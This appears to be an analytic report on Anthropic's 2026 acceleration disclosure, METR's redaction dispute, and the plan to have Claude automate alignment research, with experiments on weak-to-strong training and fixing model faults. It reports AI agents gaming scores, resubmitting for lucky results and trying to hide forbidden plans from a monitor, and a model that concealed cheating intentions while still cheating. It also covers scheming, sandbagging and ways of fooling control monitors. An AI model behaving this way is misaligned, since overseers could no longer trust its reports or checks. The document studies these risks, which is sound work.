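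The sentence of 10 November is also stronger evidence than an ordinary risk warning, because Anthropic was reporting a decision it had made. The same amendment set the price range for its shares at $70 to $78, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Investors may like to hear about fast progress, but Anthropic had just accepted that stricter safeguards should apply to it, and it warned in the filing that as Claude takes on more of the work, the organisation "may lose visibility across certain processes".

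Anthropic did not disclose in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so readers cannot check the forecast. It wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

### The dispute over the redactions

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated in advance the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to state whether a finding depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included forecasts of how future models would score, which is the kind of evidence Anthropic based its 10 November verdict on.

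METR acknowledged that the hidden evidence often had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't weigh those interpretations themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considers ideal.

In the redacted public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the factor was so close to 2. According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

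Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and under the RSP the public report is supposed to keep the company honest by letting others object. In August, outsiders who had only that report had no good reason to suspect how close the decision was.

McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He called this a trade-off, and said he thought Anthropic had made the right decision and that the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

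His second argument is convincing for descriptions of methods. If a particular way of using agents doubled the pace at Anthropic, publishing it could double the pace elsewhere. The argument is less convincing for forecasts of benchmark scores, which would show rivals how fast they had to move but not how to do it. Commercial interest and safety both favour secrecy here, so outsiders can't tell which one motivated a particular redaction.

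thezvi would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as the price of getting the report at all, and gives Anthropic credit for allowing the investigation. He repeats a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then read the full report without publishing it, which would meet most of McCandlish's concern about helping competitors. They would need technical advisers to make sense of evidence that divided METR's own team.

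On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", covering the speed of AI progress inside the company, its position under the RSP and new steps on safety and security. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic also said it would soon publish more about overall trends in acceleration. The company therefore announced its verdict before publishing the analysis that should support it. Even if it keeps its methods secret, it could state how fast it expects its next models to improve and by what date, so that others can later check the forecast.

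## The argument for having AI do alignment research

If AI makes a company's models improve twice as fast, the people making them safe have half as long to work on each one. Anthropic's answer is to use AI to speed up safety work as well. In the company's early texts, this meant AI helping people supervise other AI. It has since grown into a plan for AI to do much of the research.

### How the plan developed

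Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that developers train models partly by having people rate their answers, and that people can't rate answers they can't follow. A novice chess player, for example, can't spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Anthropic believed that "the only way to provide the necessary supervision" was for AI systems to partly supervise themselves or help people supervise them. The document mentioned only in passing that more honest and correctable models could also help with alignment research.

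Leike had gone further at OpenAI, where in 2022 he proposed a "minimum viable product" for alignment, an AI just good enough, and just safe enough, to take over the research. He announced his move to Anthropic on 28 May 2024, according to PYMNTS's *Former OpenAI Safety Head Jan Leike Joins Anthropic*. In a post that Fortune (2024) quoted, he said he would "continue the superalignment mission", a reference to the name of his old team, and listed automated alignment research among his new team's subjects. He has since described the team's problem as how to align an automated alignment researcher. The plan is circular, because the company has to align the automated researcher before it can trust that researcher's work on alignment.

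Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, gave a fuller version of the argument in *The Checklist* (September 2024), which divides the future into three periods. In the first, developers prepare. In the second, titled "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", AI can replace people in any job they can do remotely but isn't yet dramatically superhuman. By the end of that period, developers must have "fully, perfectly solved" the core of alignment, or a substitute such as making AI reliably accept correction. Bowman expected human-level automated researchers to do much of this work, while people kept enough of an overview to judge its progress. He listed no tasks for the third period, when AI is broadly superhuman, because by then it would be too late to recover from big mistakes. He stressed that these were his own views and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at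 least a few major points.

Bowman's list of preparations begins with keeping up in capabilities, since Anthropic can't study or use frontier models that it doesn't have. The plan thus gives Anthropic a safety reason to build better AI quickly, which it also has a commercial reason to do. This overlap is a reason to examine the plan's premises closely, though it doesn't make the plan wrong. One reader of the essay thought that few known lines of research could deliver a perfect solution. This reader preferred to aim lower, for AI that was about as able as top experts and that people could safely defer to, followed by years of delay before anyone built something much smarter.

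Anthropic's 2025 *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* divided parts of the problem into projects for outside researchers, and Anthropic said it lacked the capacity to do many of them itself. That year Anthropic wrote on its Alignment Science Blog that researchers were unlikely to understand alignment well enough before they had to rely on AI for the work, and even less likely to know that they did. By 2026 Anthropic had put the plan partly into use. Claude agents ran their own alignment experiments in April, and the RSP's recommendations for the industry now allow for AI doing much of the safety research.

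### The steps of the argument

Put together, these texts amount to an argument with four premises:

1. People can align an AI system that is about as capable as they are.
2. That system can do alignment research faster than people can, and in many copies.
3. People can check its work well enough to tell good research from bad.
4. With this research, people and AI can align a somewhat more capable system, which then becomes the researcher for the one after it.

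The system in the first premise doesn't have to be perfectly aligned. Bowman thought Anthropic could accept some risk at this stage, because it would not yet trust AI with the highest-stakes decisions and would probably catch bad behaviour before it led to a catastrophe. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that a safe AI researcher can't be harder to build than a safe superintelligence. Anyone who thinks people could build a safe superintelligence without AI help should therefore think they could build a safe AI researcher too, and people might be able to build the researcher even if they couldn't build the superintelligence. This makes the plan look better than having people do all the research, but it doesn't show that either will work.

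Carlsmith has since left Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, for Anthropic. He wrote the most careful account of how the plan could fail, but he is a sympathetic critic.

The claim about speed and copies has the most evidence behind it, given how much of Anthropic's other research Claude already does. Alignment experiments also suit AI well because they run on computers, researchers can inspect and alter every part of the model they are studying, and many experiments need less computing power than capabilities research does. Carlsmith notes that this last advantage would shrink if pretraining itself produced deceptive models, since researchers would then have to repeat pretraining many times to find a version that doesn't. Alignment is also a young field with few experts, which could hold AI back because developers have little good work to train it on and few people to grade the results.

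The last premise extends a single success to a series of agents. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how this would work. Many copies of Agent N work with people to align Agent N+1 and to estimate the probability that it is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to produce the estimate for Agent N+2. For this to work, each increase in ability must be small enough that the current agent can still do the research it requires.

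A chain also gives mistakes more chances to occur. If each step has a probability p of a serious error that nobody notices, the probability of getting through n steps without one is

(1 − p)^n

If each step has a 5% risk of going wrong, all ten steps go well only about 60% of the time. The risk may change along the chain. It could fall if better researchers find their predecessors' errors, but it rises if an early error leaves a model slightly dishonest, because that model helps judge the next one. The plan therefore depends heavily on how well people can check the work.

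### How AI could help people check AI

Scalable oversight is the search for ways to judge AI that keep working as AI becomes smarter than its judges. Anthropic describes three difficulties: experts disagree about hard problems, their judgements contain systematic errors, and their time is expensive. Systematic errors are the worst of these, because a model trained on people's scores can learn to predict how those scores differ from the ones its answers deserve, and then give answers that look better than they are.

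One remedy is to use the model to improve the marking. People train a first assistant on R, use it to help produce a more accurate score R′, train a better assistant on R′, and repeat. One form of assistance is *debate*, in which one AI argues that an experiment supports its conclusion, another argues that it doesn't, and a person decides who is right. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw once an AI points it out, even if they would never have found it themselves. Another form is *decomposition*, in which people and AI split a large judgement into smaller ones that a person can make. Developers can also write principles for a model to apply when it grades another model's work.

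Researchers can test these methods on questions whose answers they already know. They ask a judge who doesn't know the answer to choose between two debaters, only one of whom is arguing for the correct answer, and count how often the judge chooses correctly. Carlsmith suggests a harder version, in which physicists who don't know string theory use AI to try to reproduce recent results kept out of the AI's training data.

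He doubts that such methods can extend very far. A crowd of untrained people probably couldn't judge new work in string theory, no matter how finely the task was divided or how well AI systems debated it in front of them. Human physicists might be just as unable to judge superhuman physics. He replies that the plan initially requires less, because people only have to recognise research as good as that of the best human experts.

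Developers can also accept imperfect marking and hope that the model learns the right lesson anyway. In an experiment on *weak-to-strong generalization*, researchers trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2 to see whether GPT-4 would copy GPT-2's mistakes or do better. In *easy-to-hard generalization*, developers train a model only on problems that people can mark reliably, then test it on harder ones. If a model trained on physics problems of difficulty 1 also does well at difficulty 2, that is some reason to trust it at difficulty 3, where nobody can mark the answers. But this is always an extrapolation, and a model trying to mislead people could behave perfectly on everything they can mark.

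Anthropic also wants AI to look for misbehaviour. An automated auditor invents situations that might tempt a model to lie or cheat, runs them, and reads the transcripts. It can do this for more situations than any human team could. The work requires many judgement calls, including which behaviour to look for, how to build the situation and how to interpret a strange answer. An AI auditor might also make mistakes that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that puts the words "scheming test" in a file name that the model being tested can read.

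Interpretability offers a different kind of evidence. Researchers take a network apart to find which internal steps produce its answers, which Anthropic compared in 2023 to reviewing the code of an unfamiliar program. It thought that telling a well-aligned model from one that only pretends to be was "nearly impossible with other approaches, but merely very difficult with interpretability". Large models have far too many internal parts for people to study one at a time, so AI would have to do most of the work. People can check this work quite well. For example, if an AI claims that some component makes a model flatter its users, researchers can switch the component off and see whether the flattery stops.

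### Why a clear score makes research easier to hand over

AI learns fastest on tasks where a developer can tell immediately whether it has succeeded. People can also catch its failures most easily on these tasks. Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Examples from alignment | How reliable the judgement is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising a number | See whether the score went up | Making models cheat or flatter less often | High, if the score measures the right thing |
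| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether a model hides its aims during training | Good, judging by physics and biology |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Theories of agency, new threat models, overall safety cases | Poor, judging by philosophy and politics |

The same project can need more than one kind of judgement. In one experiment that Carlsmith cites, researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model stopped writing down these intentions but kept cheating. Judged by a simple count of the intentions it revealed, the training worked. Researchers needed further experiments to see that the training had only hidden the problem.

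Capabilities research has plenty of reliable scores, and customers ultimately pay for models that work. Alignment researchers ultimately want to know whether a very capable AI would cause a disaster if it had the chance, but they can't safely test this directly. They use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how informative the proxies are. Bowkis and colleagues use Leike's distinction between *crisp* tasks, where experts can agree on what counts as success, and *fuzzy* tasks, where they can't easily agree. Judging the proxies is a fuzzy task, and people also tend to get it wrong.

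If a company automates whatever is easiest to automate, its capabilities research will tend to speed up more than its alignment research. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that businesses also need AI to do fuzzy work, such as designing products and planning strategy, which gives developers strong commercial reasons to make AI good at it. But they may succeed only after capabilities research has sped up sharply. A company can also repeat a failed training run, losing only money and time, but a failed safety assessment might not leave anyone the chance to try again.

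Carlsmith's main proposal is that developers first automate experimental alignment research, which people can judge well, and then use a great deal of it to improve the methods for judging the rest. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people find them, or test an AI's forecasts on events that happened after its training data ended. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first automated researcher without major conceptual breakthroughs, just as they could build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves.

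This is the best answer to the problem of judging conceptual work, and it puts the work in a sensible order. But the company must still decide at some point that its automated researcher is safe enough to rely on. Carlsmith concedes that this decision is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine the results of many different experiments into one estimate of risk. He thinks people can do this without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan is most likely to go wrong at this step.

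### Mistakes that look like good research

Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer with honest AI researchers and a large body of impressive work could still badly underestimate the risk. They set aside AI that deliberately sabotages research. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next model, because the developer would then know that it had failed.

Human research contains errors too, but they give several reasons why errors in research done by AI would be harder to spot. One is that training selects for errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 10 of every 100 papers by an AI contain a serious mistake, and reviewers catch 8 of those 10. The developer then trains the AI on the reviewers' verdicts until it stops making the kinds of mistakes they catch, leaving the other 2. The reviewers are as skilled as before, but the share of mistakes they catch has fallen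 from 80% to zero, and the work looks flawless to them. The number of undetected mistakes may soon grow if persuasive errors earn more approval than dull correct results.

AI mistakes may also be unlike human ones, so that reviewers don't think to look for them, and the arguments for aligning a superintelligence may one day be too difficult for people to follow. Current models already behave in some ways that could mislead reviewers. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases, according to company figures cited in the paper. Those cases were easy to catch because everyone knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody knows in advance whether a research task is impossible.

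Even when every single result is right, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned. It runs three tests, each of which a misaligned model would pass 10% of the time and an aligned model would always pass. The new model passes all three. If the tests are independent, a misaligned model would do that only once in a thousand attempts, and the remaining risk is

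(0.2 × 0.001) / (0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8) ≈ 0.025%

If all three tests share the same blind spot, passing one means passing them all, and the remaining risk is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

The evidence looks identical in both cases, but the risk is about a hundred times higher in the second. Copies of one model are especially likely to share blind spots in their research, because they have the same weights and training. A thousand agents may also produce so many results that nobody can work out which ones rest on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues think debate and similar methods have no good solution to this yet.

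Science usually recovers from shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible ether, but better experiments and a better theory eventually made physicists give up the idea. The paper's central claim is that alignment can't count on such a recovery, because the experiment that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous model. This seems too strong for the early steps of the chain, though it becomes more convincing with each step. If a developer wrongly trusts a model that is no more capable than its staff, the developer will often find out in time, as Bowman expected.

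Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who posts as rohinmshah, compares AI researchers to new employees. A manager also risks hiring someone whose work only looks good because the manager is bad at judging it, and nobody concludes from this that companies shouldn't hire. He accepts that the risks are more severe with AI. The comparison is useful because it treats checking as a matter of degree, but checking is also where it is weakest. As Carlsmith observes, people trust a colleague's work partly because they have good reason to think the colleague is really trying. They have much less evidence that a model is. Thousands of copies of a model could also share the same blind spot, which is unlikely among the people a manager hires.

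Carlsmith would therefore evaluate the AI doing the research as well as its output, using interpretability and large studies of how models behave in unfamiliar situations. Bowkis and colleagues don't reject this. They conclude that developers must learn how to train AI to do hard-to-judge work reliably the first time, through either better oversight or predictable generalization. But they write that there has been "minimal progress on this so far", citing Leike.

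### AI that works against its overseers

Automated alignment research is harder to check if the model doing it is scheming. The model could sabotage the work, and reviewers who are good at finding honest mistakes may miss ones that a capable model has hidden. It could also hold back its best ideas, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Reviewers can reject bad work, but they can't easily tell when the model could have done much better. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that if such models were misaligned, a developer would at best lose the use of its best tools and at worst trust them and never notice the sabotage.

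Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, has long warned against having AI solve alignment. He argues that any AI able to solve it would have to understand minds, plans and people so well that it would already be dangerous, and nobody could trust its help.

Carlsmith discusses a closely related argument, which he calls "if science then scheming": serious science requires an AI that understands its own situation and plans towards distant goals, and such an AI will by default work out that its goals differ from ours and act on that. He answers that a research field can have a distant goal without every researcher having one. An agent that analyses one component of a network, or repeats an experiment with different settings, doesn't need plans for the world or much knowledge of its own situation. In April 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely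 to be scheming, and he expected that if the first good automated researchers arrived soon, they would resemble those models.

This reply is convincing for much of the experimental work, but less so for the work people most want help with. Deciding what alignment research to do next requires thinking about how AI systems might take over and how people would try to stop them. An AI that does this regularly is acquiring the knowledge that would make it dangerous, whatever its goals are.

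Carlsmith also makes the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim. He argues that an AI able to take control from people would probably be able to do top-level alignment research, because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. So someone will probably have an AI capable of this research before people lose control. But if both claims are right, AI will gain the two abilities together, and the plan needs a period in which AI can do the research but either can't take over or isn't motivated to.

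The plan also only requires each generation of AI to help align the next, not a single AI to solve alignment all at once. People can use each generation on smaller problems along the way. AI agents have already run alignment experiments, which counts against the strongest version of the objection, that AI is useless for this work until it is too dangerous to use. But the agents didn't choose the problem themselves, so we can learn little from the experiments about an AI that could do the whole job.

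If the AI researcher is a schemer, a developer could try to detect this and train a different model. It could also keep using the schemer while guarding against it. Anthropic describes this general approach, called *AI control*, as deploying a model with enough safeguards that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. One safeguard is a second AI that monitors the first. The main worry is that the monitor will fail when it matters, because the first model has found a way to fool it or because the two are cooperating.

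Carlsmith finds it frightening to get alignment research from a scheming AI, and thinks a developer should first look for another plan. If the developer goes ahead anyway, it should use the AI only for work that people can check thoroughly, and mainly to learn how to build one that doesn't scheme. That again favours experiments over conceptual research, where a scheming AI would have the most opportunity to mislead people.

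### Whether there would be enough time

A developer could build a trustworthy AI researcher and still not have time to align each new model before the next one is finished. If aligning a model takes people three years and the company finishes a new one every six months, AI would have to make alignment research at least six times as fast to keep up. By Amdahl's law, that is impossible if the part people must do, such as checking the results, makes up more than a sixth of the work. If AI also doubles the pace of capabilities research, a new model arrives every three months and people's share has to be less than a twelfth. If their share can't be made that small, the company has to check less or build more slowly.

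Carlsmith admits he has no clever answer to this. He says developers have to put enough chips, staff and effort into alignment research, and make time for it. Automation reduces the need to hold back capabilities, but he thinks trying to do years of alignment research during an explosive acceleration would be extremely dangerous, even with excellent AI researchers. Bowman made a similar point in 2024, warning that the period for having AI do alignment research might end abruptly.

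Lermen (2026), in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same facts. He argues that automating AI research could lead to an irreversible alignment failure, because human oversight breaks down as the amount of AI work grows and capability gains lead to further gains. His argument concerns automated research in general, but it is relevant to this plan because the same agents can work on both capabilities and alignment. In July 2026, Anthropic devoted a small share of its research computing to safety, which suggests that until then it had not given alignment the priority this plan would require.

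Carlsmith still prefers the plan to the alternatives he considers. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or powerful AI might be a long way off, but nobody can count on either. Governments and companies might agree to a long pause, though he worries about their ability to maintain it. AI might help scientists copy human brains into software, which would create researchers who work fast and have human values, but this too would probably require a considerable slowdown in AI development.

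He also thinks automated research would be worthwhile even if it never solved alignment, because it could produce evidence that a problem is too hard, and that evidence could persuade people to stop. Anthropic took on this task in 2023 for what it called pessimistic scenarios, in which nobody can control AI much smarter than people. But it also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. The automated researchers would then have to find the warning signs while every ordinary test was going well, and convince a company that had a lot to lose by believing them.

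## Experiments in which Claude did alignment research

Anthropic automated the checking of models before it automated the search for ways to improve them. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) presented three agents that examine another model with little human help. The first investigates a model for hidden goals. The second writes tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of its tests measured that behaviour. The third holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once to look for worrying behaviour, and it found seven of the ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Implanting the behaviours let the researchers score the agent against known answers, but implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by themselves.

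In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source automated auditor in which a judge model scores each conversation. Anthropic revised it in January 2026, partly because models can notice that they are being tested. Petri tests models for faults but doesn't repair them. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which Claude had to find its own methods.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

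In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude the open research problem of how a weaker model can train a stronger one. Research on weak-to-strong generalization studies this problem, using the weak model as a stand-in for people.

The teacher was an open model with about half a billion weights, and the student had about four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. The teacher labelled a set of examples and got many of them wrong. Claude had to find a way to train the student to be as accurate as possible, without seeing the correct labels.

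Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the teacher's own accuracy. The ceiling is the accuracy the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose, for illustration, that the floor is 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A method that brings the student to 79.4% recovers

(79.4 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.97

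or 97% of the gap, and a method that brings it to 64.6% recovers

(64.6 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.23

In this example, each percentage point of accuracy equals five points of gap, so a little luck in the test can noticeably change the score.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each had its own workspace and access to a shared forum for findings, a shared store of code, and a server that scored its attempts. The researchers gave each copy a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as interpretability or reweighting the data. The copies then chose their own ideas, ran experiments and decided what to try next.

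Two of the study's authors had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% within five days. They worked a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This is a large improvement, but the people adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more hours. If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours in total, which would have cost about $17,000 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study. So the agents got a much better result for roughly the same money. We don't know how well two people would have done with 800 hours.

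One of the agents' stranger methods recovered 75% of the gap. It uses the student's internal representations, in which examples the student treats as similar lie close together. The teacher's label for an example is more likely to be right if it matches the labels of the example's neighbours. The method keeps the half of the examples that score best on this and a few related signals, and trains the student only on those.

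Like several of the others, this method depends on what the student model has already learned. That is reasonable for a small model with no incentive to mislead, but the method might work much less well on a very capable model that had learned to hide its knowledge, which is the case people worry about most.

### How far the 97% carries over

People picked the problem, built the datasets and wrote the scoring rule, and the result depended on these choices. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), that it chose a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because success came down to a single number. Without the starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as humans had. More detailed guidance hurt the results. When the researchers prescribed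 a fixed sequence of steps, the agents stopped running small experiments to test an idea before committing to it.

The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. On a set of mathematics tasks, one noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct, so it had the student choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some trained the same method many times and kept the run that happened to score best, and some worked out hidden answers from small changes in their score. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they blocked one trick, the agents found others. Anthropic says it caught and disqualified these entries.

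Of the agents' tricks, keeping the luckiest run casts the most doubt on the 97% figure. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, so even an honest agent would tend to end up with a method that suited those test questions by chance. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing such methods on entirely new data. They applied the agents' best method from the chat task to mathematics and coding, changing only its settings. It recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where people had recovered about half as much. The second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. It is therefore safe to say that the agents beat the human baseline, but the exact figure of 97% deserves less trust.

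Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems it uses to train its products. The score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the record-setting method was apparently not tested on Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that they extracted the model's opinions too crudely. One failed attempt is weak evidence that such methods can't work at full scale, but it was the only attempt, so in April nobody had shown that the agents' discoveries could improve a real Claude model.

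Anthropic chose this problem because it hopes that a good way of learning from flawed labels would let people train AI on tasks they can't mark reliably, such as planning a research project. The method would have to carry over from tasks with known answers to tasks without them, which is a bigger step than from chat to coding.

### Training out ten known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude the more practical job of training a known fault out of a model. They renamed a later version *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which fits the results better because they studied only faults that public tests could already measure.

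| Failure | Behaviour Claude had to reduce | What was new in the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | New questions, with repeated pushback |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | An agent using tools |
| Power seeking | Covert or harmful actions for needless advantage | Games the agents had not seen |
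| Deception | Stating something the model privately knows to be false | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | Two-person scenes and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information where it shouldn't | European data protection law |
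| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | Choices in text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | Science questions |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Four agents first wrote a shared survey of the research literature. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

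1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, search the web and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper describing the method before seeing any result, so that the explanation can't change to fit the outcome.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, also a copy of Opus 4.8, which rejects methods that use test questions or copy the behaviour of Claude or another stronger model.
4. Train the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
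5. Send the trained model to a separate program for scoring, and post the result for the other agents.

The score was again a share of a gap, this time between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. The agents worked against three to five tests per failure, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, its score is

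(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.43

while an ordinary average would give 0.63. A method that fails to improve even one test scores zero. An agent therefore couldn't win by fixing the easy tests and neglecting the hard one.

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, models trained with the top method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents never saw. Tests with Petri showed improvements in almost every case, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These gains transferred better than those in April, probably because the agents had to satisfy several tests at once. When Chen and colleagues gave agents only one test, the improvement didn't generalise.

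### Side effects and cheating

Training a model to behave better can make it worse at other things. For example, a model that refuses every request never helps with a harmful one, but it doesn't help with harmless ones either. Chen and colleagues retested each model's general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and disqualified any method that caused a statistically clear drop. Each test had only 200 or 300 questions, so a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 percentage points to count.

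Smaller drops got through. Chen and colleagues report in an appendix that instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Math scores fell by 10 points in the model trained not to hack rewards. Any one of these drops could be chance, but a fall in instruction-following in all ten cases probably isn't. Knowledge scores mostly held up. Anthropic announced that Claude had found fixes "without degrading capabilities", which is too generous, because customers would notice if a model became 10 points worse at following instructions.

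The agents cheated less visibly than in April. Chen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the tests, and in eight an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Resubmission was the only kind of cheating that reached the top three.

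The eight attempts to fool the monitor are few, but they are the most worrying, because an automated lab would depend on such monitors. The 2.4% figure is a minimum, because the model looking for cheating was the same as the one doing the research, and it relied partly on agents writing down what they intended. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

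### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the study's team then implemented and scored on the same tests. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

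Anthropic doesn't call this a direct comparison, because the people never saw scores for their ideas and couldn't revise them. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the target behaviour and passed the check for side effects. Some of those ideas might have needed only a small correction, which an agent in the same position could have made half an hour later.

Claude's result is also the best of about 150 attempts per failure, which makes it look better than it is. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved a score by three points, the highest score would be about eight points above the true value. The hidden tests and Petri are less affected by this problem, so they are better evidence that the methods work.

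The difference between Claude and people looks especially large on deception in Anthropic's chart, where Claude closes 85% of the gap and people close 20%. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* presents the 20% as what ordinary human work achieves. But that figure is the average for six people's ideas, while the 85% is for Claude's best methods. Anthropic also writes that Claude's best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. That would put the human proposal, which was made without any test runs, at roughly 65% if Anthropic means percentage points, or 71% if it means a proportion.

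In another part of the study, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. Different starting points did help a great deal in the April study, but they were vague and mainly kept the agents from all trying the same thing, whereas each agent in the August study got one specific proposal.

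Every agent in August could also read a survey of published human work, and most used similar methods. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an existing technique. It is less surprising that the agents needed no further human guidance, given what they could already read.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

Chen and colleagues then ran an experiment closer to what Anthropic's plan requires, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8 that lacked most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

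The winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic says makes it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's normal procedure. But the normal procedure has to prepare a model for far more than ten failures. Sonnet 5 also worked directly towards a good Petri score, and Petri produced the final score, so part of the gain may be specific to Petri. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model refuse harmless requests or notice more often that it was being tested, which rules out two easy ways to look safe. They didn't check whether the improvement would survive the further reinforcement learning that a company would normally want to do.

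This is still better evidence than the failed trial on Sonnet 4, because Claude's work clearly changed a frontier model. But the two models were close in ability. Sonnet 5 scored 156 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Opus 4.8 scored 158. If Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year, as METR's measurements with a similar index suggest, two points is less than a month of progress.

### Research without a score

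In both of Anthropic's studies, the agents could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for the conference.

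One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data receives data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional credit for chips.

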